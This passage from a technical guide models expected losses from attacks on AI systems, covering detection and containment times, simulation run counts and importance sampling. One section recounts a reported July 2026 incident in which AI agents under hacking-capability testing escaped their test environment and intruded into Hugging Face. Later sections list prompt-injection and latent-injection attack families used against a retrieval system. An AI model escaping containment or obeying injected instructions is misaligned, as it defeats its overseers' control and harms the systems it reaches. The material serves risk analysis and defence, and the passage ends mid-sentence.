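With exponential detection times, the average of e^(gD) is 1 / (1 − gμ_D), but only if g is less than 1/μ_D. If the mean detection time is 24 hours, the limit is 1/24 per hour, at which the harm doubles about every 17 hours. At that rate or any faster one, the expected loss is infinite, because the chance that the attack is still undetected shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 24 hours while the harm grows by at least the same factor. Each additional day therefore adds at least as much to the average as the day before, so the sum grows without limit.

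A simulation will not show that the expected loss is infinite. In 10,000 runs, the longest detection time is typically around 220 hours, so every simulated loss is finite and so is their average. The warning sign is an average that keeps rising as the analyst adds runs. Switching to a log-normal distribution, a common choice for durations, makes the problem worse, because its tail is so heavy that the expected loss is infinite at any growth rate above zero.

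In practice, growth ends when the attack runs out of customers, agents or money, or when a scheduled audit finds it. The model should include that limit, supported by evidence, because the expected loss can depend on it more than on any other input.

When harm grows slowly enough for the average loss to be finite, faster detection saves more than it does when harm is steady. The table compares the three patterns of harm, using exponentially distributed times with means of 24 and 6 hours. The growing harm starts at $1,000 an hour and doubles every 33 hours.

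| Pattern of harm | Current times | Detection time halved | Response time halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $30,000 | $18,000 (−40%) | $27,000 (−10%) |
| Levels off at 10 | 8.2 | 7.2 (−12%) | 7.7 (−5%) |
| Grows | $61,700 | $25,100 (−59%) | $54,400 (−12%) |

### A race between attacker and defender

Other attacks do nearly all their harm at the end, when a fraudulent payment goes through or the last part of a stolen model leaves the building. The defender either stops such an attack in time or doesn't. If the attacker needs an exponentially distributed time with rate a, and detection has rate d, the attack finishes first with probability

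a / (a + d)

A rate is one divided by the mean time. When both take 24 hours on average, the attacker wins half the time, and halving the detection time reduces that to a third. Against a fast attack, the same improvement achieves much less:

| Mean time the attack needs | Attacker wins, 24-hour detection | Attacker wins, 12-hour detection |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 50% | 33% |
| 48 minutes | 97% | 94% |
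| 5 minutes | 99.7% | 99.3% |

The 48-minute figure comes from security vendors' reports for 2025, cited in *Quantifying AI Impact in Post-Compromise Incident Response* (Abid and Nanda, 2025). It is the average time intruders took to break out from their first foothold, and the fastest took 51 seconds. Breaking out is usually a step towards the harm, so a complete attack may take longer. But if an automated attack is over in 48 minutes, the defender needs to detect attacks in 48 minutes on average, 30 times faster than the current 24 hours, just to catch half of them in time.

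Detection alone doesn't stop the attack either. The defender has to finish responding before the attacker finishes, and with an exponential response time of rate q, the chance of that is

d / (a + d) × q / (a + q)

A mean response time of 6 hours reduces the defender's chance of stopping the 48-minute attack from 3.2% to 0.4%. Halving the detection time raises that chance to only 0.7%. Automatically cutting off the assistant's access would help far more.

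This formula also explains the score of 8.2. An attack that needs 10 hours on average finishes before containment 82% of the time, and 82% of 10 points is 8.2. So the flattening curve is exactly right for an attack that does all its harm at one moment, if that moment arrives at random at a rate of k per hour. For such an attack, faster detection really does reduce the expected harm only slightly.

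### Harm that can be undone

A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment quickly may be able to recall it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, build this into a loss formula for AI agents. They start from the way banks estimate credit losses, as the probability of default times the share of the loan lost times the amount owed. For an agent, the three factors become the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning the money, records or systems that the action can reach. The severity is

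severity = magnitude × (1 − P(detected in time) × P(remedied if detected))

Suppose the bank can recall a payment within 24 hours, its detection times are exponential with a mean of 24 hours, and 80% of recalls succeed. The bank then detects 63% of bad payments in time and recovers 0.63 × 0.80, or 51%, of the money. Halving the mean detection time raises the recovered share to 69%, which cuts the unrecovered loss by 38%. Even instant detection would leave a fifth of the money unrecovered, because some recalls fail.

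The recoverable share measures harm that somebody can reverse, not harm prevented by stopping an ongoing loss. Nobody can recall a leaked customer record, so the recoverable share of records already copied is zero, but quick detection still protects the records that the attacker hasn't reached. The duration formulas are therefore the right ones for the assistant. An analyst who applies both the recoverable share and a duration formula to the same loss has to avoid counting the benefit of faster detection twice.

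For the probability of a harmful action, Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula as for at least one success in repeated attempts:

1 − (1 − h)^T

where T is now the number of steps that the agent takes before a review and h is the chance that any one step is harmful. They write that doubling T raises this probability "super-linearly" when h is small. In fact it always rises less than in proportion. With their figures of 0.4% per step and 12 steps, the probability is 4.7%, and with 24 steps it is 9.2%, slightly less than double. Under attack, they set the chance per step at 18%, and doubling the steps raises the probability only from 91% to 99%.

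A second harmful action in the same session does not raise this probability, but the expected number of harmful actions, h × T, doubles when T doubles. If each action causes a separate loss, the simulation should count them all. A loss that rises faster than T requires another mechanism, such as an agent gaining new permissions as it works.

Nagaraj and Lee are more convincing when they warn against treating the factors as independent. A capable attacker can simultaneously make harmful actions more likely, suppress the logs that would reveal them and reach more of the system. In their illustrative simulation of 500,000 customer sessions, an attack occurs in 3% of sessions. During an attack, the recoverable share of the harm falls from 85% to 25%, which makes the remaining share five times as large, and the blast radius grows by a factor of 2.5. Multiplying the average of each factor gives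 an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated average is $1,775, 2.1 times as much. A detection rate measured on ordinary mistakes is therefore weak evidence of how well detection works when an attacker is trying to hide.

### A bound on the time to containment

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that watches an AI system in operation, keeps a rating of the risk from its data, hardware and models, and restricts whichever exceeds its allowance. They prove that the expected time from the start of a problem to its containment is at most

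Δ/c + E[V] / (αη − ε)

The first term bounds the detection time. Δ is the distance between the rating's underlying value at the start and the level it is moving toward, and c reflects how fast the monitor follows the change. The second term bounds the response time. V is the squared excess over the allowances at the moment of detection, α is the share of V that the restrictions remove in each monitoring cycle, ε accounts for random disturbances, and η is the excess that still counts as safe.

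The split is useful because it shows which half of the process is slow, but an analyst should not enter the bound in a simulation as if it were the mean. Suppose that one rating is 0.3 above its allowance at detection, so V is 0.09, and that the system counts as safe once V falls to 0.01. If there are no disturbances and the restrictions remove 20% of V in every cycle, containment takes 10 cycles. The bound gives 0.09 / (0.20 × 0.01), or 45 cycles.

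To derive the detection term, Banerjee and Raju also assume that the monitor knows the size of the change and uses it correctly from the moment the change occurs. An attacker does not announce the size or timing of a change, so real detection could take much longer than Δ/c.

They also define an "excess-risk-time" that sums V over the cycles until containment, so a large, short problem can count as much as a small, long one. This is the same idea as integrating r(t), but the sum starts at detection, so in the assistant's case it would leave out the first 24 of the 30 hours.

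### Attacks that nobody detects

Recorded detection times leave out attacks that nobody detected. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) illustrates the problem with 1,000 simulated attacks on a small factory. With fixed defences, the mean time to detection is 196 minutes and the mean time to containment is 310. With ADS-OT, a system that adjusts monitoring and access as suspicion grows, the times are 51 and 90 minutes. Both times are measured from the attacker's first action, so the response time is roughly the difference between them, which is 114 minutes with fixed defences and 39 with ADS-OT. Adding the two published figures would count the detection time twice.

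Ghanem calculates these means only "over episodes where the event occurs", so the mean time to containment leaves out attacks that were never contained. The attacker reached the factory's production process in 24.7% of attacks with the fixed defences and in 3.3% with ADS-OT. If defenders took a week to contain each of those attacks and contained the rest in the published mean times, the overall mean would be about 45 hours instead of 5 with the fixed defences, and 7 hours instead of 1.5 with ADS-OT. ADS-OT would still be faster, but both published means would be far too low.

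Leaving missed attacks out of the mean detection time can reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose one monitor finds half of all attacks after 2 hours and misses the rest. Another finds the same half after 2 hours and the other half after 40. The second is clearly better, but its mean detection time is 21 hours, compared with 2 for the first.

A company can avoid this error when it measures its own detection times. Suppose that a red team runs 20 attacks, each for up to 72 hours, and staff notice 15 of them after an average of 10 hours. The five that nobody noticed also lasted at least 72 hours each. If detection times are exponential, the best estimate of the mean is the total time under attack divided by the number of detections:

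(15 × 10 + 5 × 72) / 15 = 34 hours

That is more than three times the average of the detected cases. It still assumes that staff would have found the other five eventually. If those five used a route that the company doesn't log, waiting longer would not have helped, and the model needs a separate probability that the monitor can't detect an attack.

A small share of invisible attacks can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose that 90% of attacks on the assistant last an average of 30 hours, and the other 10% continue until a quarterly audit, lasting an average of about 1,100 hours including the response. The mean across all attacks is 137 hours. Halving the detection time for visible attacks reduces the mean by 8%, to 126 hours, compared with a 40% reduction in the model without invisible attacks. Halving the share of invisible attacks reduces it by 39%, to 84 hours. The company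 would therefore gain far more from logging the missing route than from speeding up its existing alerts.

Abid and Nanda propose a measure called detection coverage, the share of an attacker's AI-related actions that the organisation logs or flags. It would be wrong to enter this in a simulation as the chance of detecting an attack, because an attack can consist of many actions. In one of their scenarios, coverage is 44%. If each action had an independent 44% chance of discovery, staff would notice an attack of ten actions 99.7% of the time. In that scenario, however, the company kept no logs of the AI assistant that the attacker used, so the failures to detect actions were not independent. Someone noticed the attack because of a login from an unusual place.

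### Times from the July 2026 intrusion

Few incidents involving AI have published timelines. The most detailed come from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary, which dates the recovered actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems from 11 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and took its first containment measures the next day.

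The duration depends on whose loss the analyst is estimating:

| What the clock measures | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | 13 July | At most 62 hours |
| All actions that Hugging Face recovered | 9 July | 13 July | 108 hours |
| Activity as OpenAI experienced it | 8 July | 20 July | 12 days |

Of OpenAI's 12 days, about 11 were detection and one was response, so faster detection would have saved the most time. In an earlier episode in the same environment, detection took about one day and response took about eight. Agents took over an internal software repository on 26 June, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff investigated and linked the activity to a test, but the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, OpenAI had detected the problem but not remedied it.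 The company took the repository offline on 5 July.

Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out of containment. An analyst who treats the two episodes as one attack gets a single duration of 24 days instead of separate durations of 9 and 12 days.

Activity in the Hugging Face intrusion came in bursts, with 44% of the actions falling on 11 July, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Cutting off access at the end of 10 July would have prevented about 72% of the actions, while doing so a day later would have prevented only 28%. These counts are a reason to doubt that actions occur at a constant rate, though they don't measure harm. The attack also went from a first foothold to control of several server clusters in less than 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline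 of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

Thirteen hours is still slow enough for ordinary improvements in detection to matter. If detection times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 24 hours, there is a 58% chance that the defender won't notice such an attack within 13 hours. Halving the mean to 12 hours reduces that chance to 34%. noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but that nobody gave them enough priority or connected them in time. In a simulation, detection time should therefore run until a person or program recognises the attack, not until the first alert in a log.

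### Staff hours and what counts as contained

The Hugging Face attack spread over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). If staff instead work only from nine to five on weekdays and alerts arrive at random, an alert waits about 15 hours on average before anyone sees it, and weekends account for 80% of that wait. A simulation can draw the hour and day of each alert and add the wait, which gives a more realistic spread of response times than a single distribution. The wait will be even longer if an attacker deliberately starts on Friday evening.

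Response time also depends on what containment involves. Blocking the attacker's account contains the script that copies order records, but it isn't enough if the attacker has changed the AI system itself. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry project, lists possible measures such as returning to an earlier version of the model, removing poisoned entries from an agent's memory and rebuilding the database it retrieves information from. Until staff repair the system, it can keep harming users after the attacker has gone.

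Abid and Nanda measure response by "containment latency", the time from detection until the attacker loses access to the AI tools. They rate up to 10 minutes as good and more than 20 as poor. These limits are expert judgements, and the times in their two scenarios, 65 and 22 minutes, are invented. They rate 22 minutes as moderate, although it is poor by their own scale. An analyst who uses any of these numbers should label them as assumed.

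### What breach surveys add

In IBM's 2026 survey of data breaches, organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 more to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that the total of 247 days was 2.5% higher than the year before and the first increase after five years of improvement. Detection takes up 74% of the total, close to the 80% in the assistant's example, but the times are about 200 times as long. The survey covers breaches of all kinds, most of which did not involve an attack on an AI system. It includes only organisations that knew they had suffered an incident, as Alston Privacy (2026) notes, so it leaves out undetected breaches.

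The survey data also allow a rough test of the steady-harm model. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average and shorter ones $4.32 million, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The overall average was $4.99 million, so about half the breaches must have been in each group. If the shorter ones lasted 120 days on average, the longer ones must have lasted about 370. That is roughly three times as long, but the longer ones cost only 31% more.

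A straight line through these two points gives a fixed cost of about $3.7 million plus $5,300 per day. On this line, halving the 183-day detection time would save about $480,000, or 10% of the average cost. If the loss were strictly proportional to duration, it would fall by 37%. The 120 days is an assumption, and the $5,300 may not be the effect of time at all. Large organisations with data in many places probably take longer to find a breach and also pay more for it. If so, faster detection would save less than this estimate.

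## Decide how many runs to make

More runs reduce the simulation error. The number needed depends on how precise the result has to be and how much the loss varies between runs.

### The standard error of an average

Let s be the standard deviation of the loss across runs. If the runs are independent, their variances add up, so the sum of n losses has a variance of n × s². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The square root of this is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the simulated average and the true expected loss:

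standard error = s / √n

With enough runs, the average follows a normal distribution, so it lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true value 95% of the time. To get within a margin e of the true value with that confidence, the analyst needs

n = (1.96 × s / e)²

runs. In the original version of the customer-service assistant, with triangular severities, the annual loss has a standard deviation of about $136,000. Estimating its expected loss to within $5,000 takes about 2,800 runs. Getting within $1,000 takes about 71,000, because five times the precision requires 25 times the runs. With log-normal severities, the standard deviation rises to about $260,000, and the $5,000 margin takes about 10,400 runs.

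The number of uncertain inputs does not appear in the formula, so a model with 50 of them needs no more runs than one with five if their losses vary equally. Carnegie Mellon University's *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation, or, “Monte Carlo”* (2024) explains that this is one of the method's main advantages over numerical integration, whose workload typically grows exponentially with the number of variables.

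Extra runs add little once the simulation error is well below the error in the inputs. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) lists 719 malicious data breaches whose losses have a standard deviation 7.5 times their mean, so the mean has a standard error of 28%. An analyst who uses that mean as the average severity gains almost nothing by reducing the simulation error from 2% to 0.2%, which takes 100 times as many runs.

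### Rare events

The share of runs in which an event occurs is also an average, of ones and zeros, and its standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the event's probability. This is largest when p is one half, so 2,500 runs are enough to estimate any probability with a standard error of one percentage point. But an error of one percentage point is useless for an event with a probability of 0.1%. For a standard error that is a fraction r of the probability itself, the run count is

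n = (1 − p) / (p × r²)

With p at 0.001 and r at 10%, this gives about 100,000 runs.

Using far fewer runs can produce a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose the assistant also has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, which adds $50,000 to its expected annual loss. The chance that 1,000 runs contain no such loss is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and the estimate is then about $50,000 too low. There is also a 37% chance of exactly one such loss, which makes the average roughly right, and a 26% chance of two or more, which makes it at least $50,000 too high. The true standard error is about $50,000, but in the 37% of simulations without the loss, the analyst would calculate about $4,300 because s comes only from the ordinary injections.

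The analyst can easily avoid this problem by adding the $50,000 directly and simulating only the other losses. Rare results that come from a combination of events, such as several safeguards failing in the same week, still require either many runs or a better sampling method.

If an event never occurs in the simulation, the rule of three gives an upper limit for its probability. When an event has probability p in each run, the chance that it never occurs in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without the event, the analyst can be 95% confident that its probability in the model is below 0.3%, or about one year in 330 if each run simulates a year. The same rule applies to red-team tests. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the upper limit for the probability of success is 1.5%.

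### Percentiles

The 99th percentile of 1,000 runs is the 990th smallest loss, so only ten runs lie above it. Dong and Nakayama, in *A Tutorial on Quantile Estimation via Monte Carlo*, give its standard error in large samples as

√(p × (1 − p) / n) / f

where p is now 0.99 and f is the probability density of the loss at that percentile, or roughly the share of runs per dollar. In the tail, runs are sparse, so f is small and the error is large. For the assistant with triangular severities, the standard errors are approximately:

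| Run count | Average | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $13,600 | $47,000 | Too few runs |
| 1,000 | $4,300 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,400 | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| 100,000 | $430 | $1,500 | $3,000 |

An interval based on ranks does not require estimating f. In 1,000 runs, an average of 10 losses exceed the true 99th percentile, and the number is between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. The true percentile therefore lies between the 17th largest and the 4th largest simulated loss with about 96% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. For the assistant, this interval typically runs from about $500,000 to $630,000. For a single attack with the much wider log-normal severity used to illustrate capped scores (median $100,000, σ = 2), it runs from about $7 million to $20 million.

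Dong and Nakayama note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires safety assessments of nuclear plants to account for this sampling error. An analyst who reports a 99th percentile for an AI system should also give its confidence interval.

### When the standard error is misleading

According to course notes from McGill University, the formula s/√n requires the loss to have a finite variance. Some heavy-tailed distributions have an infinite variance. If the chance of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to x^−α for large losses, the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less (*Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, 2025). Any set of simulated losses still has a finite s, so the formula produces a standard error even when the variance is infinite, but that standard error is meaningless.

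The extreme costs in the assistant's finished record, for example, follow a generalised Pareto distribution with a shape parameter ξ of 0.5. Since α is 1/ξ, or 2, the variance is infinite. If ξ were 0.8, the simulated average would still approach the true mean, but its error would shrink in proportion to n^−0.2 instead of n^−0.5. Halving the error would then take 32 times as many runs instead of four times as many.

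If α is 1 or less, adding runs doesn't help at all. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studied insurance claims from more than 150 cyber incidents between 2020 and 2024, each with at least two victims. Their best power-law fit had an α of 0.74. If a simulation drew losses from this tail, the average loss would typically more than double with every tenfold increase in runs. But they measured an incident's size by its number of victims, not its cost. A log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean and variance, also fitted slightly better, although the difference was not statistically significant.

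The standard error can be too low even when the variance is finite. With the log-normal severity that has a σ of 2, half of the mean squared loss comes from losses above $298 million, which occur in about one successful attack in 32,000. A simulation of 1,000 attacks will almost certainly contain none of them, so both s and the standard error will be too low. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) fits an even wider log-normal distribution to recorded losses, with a mean of $16.8 million, about 156 times the median. For a log-normal distribution, (standard deviation / mean)² = (mean / median)² − 1, so estimating this mean to within 10% would take about 9 million simulated incidents.

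An analyst can look for this problem in several ways:

- Plot the average of the first n runs against n. If the line drifts down and occasionally jumps up, a few large losses determine the average.
- Divide the largest loss by the total of all losses. In 1,000 runs of the assistant with triangular severities, the worst year typically makes up less than 1% of the total. In 1,000 attacks with a σ of 2, the worst attack makes up around 8%.
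- Plot the exceedance curve with logarithmic scales on both axes. The slope in the tail is −α, so a slope shallower than −2 suggests an infinite variance.
- Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest losses and look at its shape parameter.

For that last check, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives thresholds. Above 0.5 the variance is infinite, and above about 0.7 the average converges too slowly to be practical and its estimated error is unreliable. These thresholds are only a guide for ordinary simulated losses, because the paper developed them for weighted samples. They can also flag distributions whose variance is finite, but the choice of run count depends on how a distribution behaves at practical sample sizes. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) mentions cases that behave at those sizes exactly as if the variance were infinite. The log-normal with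 a σ of 2 is similar, because its exceedance curve has a slope of only about −1.3 at the 99th percentile.

If a check fails, the analyst should first look for a real limit on the loss, such as the value of the company, and include it in the model. If there is no such limit, it is better to report percentiles, which exist for every distribution. The paper on blackout costs suggests averaging the logarithm of the cost, which converges quickly even when the mean cost is infinite. But this average, like a logarithmic impact score, cannot replace the expected loss in a budget.

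### From a pilot to the final run count

These formulas need s, which the analyst doesn't know before running the simulation. A small pilot simulation supplies it:

1. Decide which results to report and what margin each one needs. If a difference of $5,000 in the expected loss would not change any decision, a smaller margin is unnecessary.
2. Make 1,000 pilot runs, calculate s and find the run count for the average.
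3. Repeat the pilot 20 times with different random values. The standard deviation of the 20 estimates of a percentile is its standard error at 1,000 runs.
4. Scale that error up or down with √n. For the assistant's 99th percentile, the error at 1,000 runs is about $30,000, so a margin of $10,000 takes about 35,000 runs.
5. Run the full simulation with the largest run count from steps 2 and 4, and check for a heavy tail.
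6. Repeat the full simulation a few times. If the results differ by much more than the margins, the pilot missed something.
7. Report the run count and the margins, and round the results accordingly.

For a model as small as the assistant's, a computer can make 100,000 runs in seconds, so it is easier to start with that many and check that the margins are small enough. The calculation is more useful when runs are slow or expensive, such as when each one sends real prompts to a language model.

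### Using the same random draws to compare options

An analyst who compares two options needs a precise estimate of the difference between them, which can be much harder to get than a precise estimate of either one. Suppose a filter would block 20% of the injections that now succeed against the assistant, for an expected saving of $24,000 a year. If the analyst simulates 1,000 years without the filter and 1,000 with it, the estimated saving has a standard error of about $5,800. With only 100 years of each, the filter has about a one in ten chance of appearing to increase the loss.

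Much of this error arises because the two simulations have different attacks. Simulating the same attacks with and without the filter reduces it. For every attempt, the computer draws a number between 0 and 1. The attack succeeds if the number is below 0.05 without the filter, or below 0.04 with it. Each attack has the same severity either way, so the difference between the two annual losses is just the cost of the attacks that the filter blocked. The standard error at 1,000 runs falls to about $1,900, which would take nine times as many runs to match with separate draws. Shared draws also ensure that the filter never appears to increase the loss.

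Starting both simulations from the same seed, the number that sets a computer's random sequence, isn't enough to keep their random draws matched. The basic algorithm draws a severity only when an attack succeeds. The first time an attack succeeds in only one simulation, that simulation uses an extra random number, and every later draw is out of step. The analyst can prevent this by drawing a severity for every attempt, successful or not, or by using a separate random sequence for each input.

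In *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions*, Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues (2026) used pairs in a simulation of attacks that spread through hospital technology. In one network of each pair, the most exposed devices were also the most important to patient care, and in the other they were not. Across 20 pairs, the mean difference in their clinical impact index was 0.938, with a 95% interval from 0.895 to 0.981. If the index varied as much from pair to pair as it did between networks in another of their experiments, using separate draws instead of pairs would have made that interval about five times as wide.

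### Importance sampling for rare events

Importance sampling deliberately makes a rare event common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Each run gets a weight:

weight = probability of the run in the real model / probability of the run in the altered model

Suppose the company would have to withdraw the assistant after six successful injections in one year. The number of successful injections per year follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the probability of six or more is 0.059%, or about one year in 1,700. Ordinary simulation needs about 168,000 runs to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

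The analyst can instead draw the number of successes, N, from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6, so that more than half of the runs have six or more successes. Each of these runs gets a weight of e⁵ / 6ᴺ, which is 0.0032 for six successes and 0.0005 for seven. Runs with fewer than six count as zero. The average over all runs is the estimated probability, and about 370 runs are enough for the same 10% error.

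A badly chosen altered model can be worse than the original model. With a mean of 20, nearly every run has far more than six successes and a tiny weight, while runs with exactly six, which matter most, almost never occur. Reaching the 10% error then takes about 400,000 runs. A simulation of 1,000 runs has an 83% chance of containing no run with exactly six successes, and in that case the estimate averages only a seventh of the true probability.

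The spread of the weighted results may not show whether more runs are needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that a small estimated variance is necessary for convergence but not sufficient. An analyst who stops as soon as the estimated variance is small is therefore likely to stop too early. Trying several altered models and checking whether they give similar estimates is safer.

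Importance sampling can also help to estimate one of the simulation's inputs, the attack success rate, when it is too low to measure with ordinary tests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often language models give a harmful answer to a particular request. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had studied small models and a different kind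 of rare output, and also found that importance sampling works better than random sampling.

Such low rates matter if attackers can repeat a request as often as they like. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

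The method needs access to the model's weights, so a company that rents its model from a provider can't use it. Its estimate also applies only to one wording of a request. Rephrasing one question raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. So even a precise estimate for one wording can be a poor input for a simulation of attackers who try many wordings.

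### Run counts in published studies

Published threat simulations use anything from a hundred to hundreds of thousands of runs, often without explaining why. *Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection* (Gonzalez-Granadillo, Ponchel and colleagues, 2014), a study of security investments, estimated annual losses from 250 runs and gave no reason for that number. For the assistant, 250 runs would give a standard error of 7% of the expected loss, which is enough for a first estimate. In the study's method, experts choose a severity level, and a "minor" loss of assets counts as $1,000 while a "serious" one counts as $1,000,000, so choosing the wrong level would affect the estimate far more than the number of runs.

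Patel and colleagues also used 100 runs without explaining why, but they did report the simulation error. In a highly connected network, the average cyber exposure (a weighted count of compromised devices) was 22.6, with a 95% interval from 21.9 to 23.3. The margin of error was only 3% because exposure varied little from run to run, so 100 runs were plenty for this outcome.

However, all 100 runs used the same randomly generated network. When Patel and colleagues generated 20 different networks, the average exposure was 21.4, which is outside the interval from the 100 runs. The networks' averages had a standard deviation of 1.5, about four times the standard error from the 100 runs. More runs on the first network would only have narrowed the interval around a figure specific to that network. The study's main result, that a connected network has 56% more exposure than a segmented one, comes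 from a single-network comparison. Across the 20 networks, the difference was 46%. Patel and colleagues do warn that their intervals apply only to the modelled setup and that variation between networks needs separate reporting. The general rule is to redraw everything random in every run, unless the estimate is meant for one particular network.

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) simulated how hospitals of three sizes would manage their AI agents under four kinds of governance, running each of the 12 combinations 1,000 times. The authors chose 1,000 runs to get stable averages, and wrote that convergence "should be confirmed" before final submission by reporting the averages after 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 runs. The paper doesn't report this check.

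The comparison would very probably have passed. For the medium-sized hospital, the smallest difference between the proposed governance system and a generic one is about one standard deviation, which is 22 standard errors at 1,000 runs. But the check is weaker than it looks, because the averages after 750 and 1,000 runs share 750 runs. The typical change between them is only about 60% of the standard error, so they can agree closely even if both are wrong. The confidence intervals in the paper's charts are more informative.

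One of its results is based on far fewer events. Prakash and colleagues report that incidents become about 2.8 times as frequent when the central control system fails. The system has a 0.5% chance of failing each month, so 1,000 six-month runs would include only about 30 failures per hospital. If the 2.8 estimate comes from the main simulation, it is much less precise than the other results.

Prakash and colleagues found all 105 of their statistical comparisons significant at the 0.1% level, but significance in a simulation depends on the number of runs. A difference of 0.15 standard deviations reaches that level with 1,000 runs per group, and 0.015 is enough with 100,000, so an analyst can make almost any difference significant by adding runs. The researchers sensibly put more weight on the size of the differences.

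ThreatFinderAI, the threat modelling tool tested at a law firm, makes 100,000 runs. Von der Assen and colleagues don't explain this number or report the simulation error, and they print the results to the nearest franc. The spread of the published percentiles suggests that the median loss from departing customers, 1,822,151 francs, has a standard error of about 3,500 francs, so only the first three digits mean much. This error is tiny compared with the mismatch between the median and the tool's inputs, which more runs would not correct.

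Henderson and colleagues give an even clearer example of how most of the uncertainty can remain after many runs. They refitted their model to 10,000 resampled versions of the claims data to estimate how often an incident 100 times the size of the largest in the data would occur. The average estimate was once every 206 years. With 10,000 resamples, the standard error of that average is only about six years, but the individual estimates had a standard deviation of 621 years, because 150 incidents provide little information about one so much larger.

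### Fixed seeds

Both healthcare studies set the random seed to 42. With the same code, software versions and inputs, anyone who uses that seed will get the same results to the last digit. This helps others check the work and makes programming errors easier to find.

Fixing the random seed doesn't reduce the simulation error, and can hide it. If an analyst runs the assistant's model 1,000 times with seed 42 and gets $126,000, repeating the simulation with that seed will always give $126,000, although the true expected loss is $120,000. Another seed might give $117,000. An analyst could also try several seeds and publish only the most convenient result. The best protection is to publish the seed along with the results from several other seeds.

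## Compare safeguards: a published study recomputed

Whether a safeguard is worth buying depends on its price as well as its saving. The filter that saves the customer-service assistant's owner $24,000 a year is a good purchase at $10,000 a year and a bad one at $30,000. Return on control expresses this as a ratio:

return on control = (expected loss without the safeguard − expected loss with it) / cost of the safeguard

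The filter's return on control is 2.4 at the lower price and 0.8 at the higher. A safeguard pays for itself if this return is above 1. An older measure, return on security investment, subtracts the cost before dividing by it, as the FAIR Institute's *Measuring the Return on Cyber Risk Reduction* shows, so its values are always 1 lower and its break-even point is 0. Anyone who confuses the two may read a return on control of 0.5 as a 50% profit, when it is a 50% loss.

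*Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings, 2025) reports the return on control for three safeguards: 9.83 for access control, 5.97 for redaction and 0.05 for an output filter. The paper also includes the test counts and loss ranges, so anyone can recompute these figures by hand.

### The system and the tests

The researchers built a retrieval-augmented generation system, which looks up documents relevant to a user's question and passes them to a language model. The documents were 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. The model was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models most companies use.

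They attacked the system with Garak, an open-source tool that sends scripted attacks to a language model and scores the answers automatically. There were five families of attack:

- Personal data: requests designed to extract names and numbers. The researchers wrote this test themselves and took the other four from Garak.
- Latent injection: instructions hidden in text that the model is supposed to treat as retrieved material.
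- Prompt injection: direct instructions to abandon the assigned task.
- Divergence: attempts to make the model repeat text supplied by the attacker.
- Attack generation: prompts written by a second model to make the first one fail.

The study ran every test on the system without safeguards and then with one safeguard at a time. Access control determines whether a request can retrieve the documents. Redaction, with Microsoft's Presidio software, replaces names and numbers in the retrieved documents before they reach the model. The output filter, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, checks the finished answer against a policy file.

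The table gives the number of successful attacks, followed by the success rate estimated with Laplace's rule:

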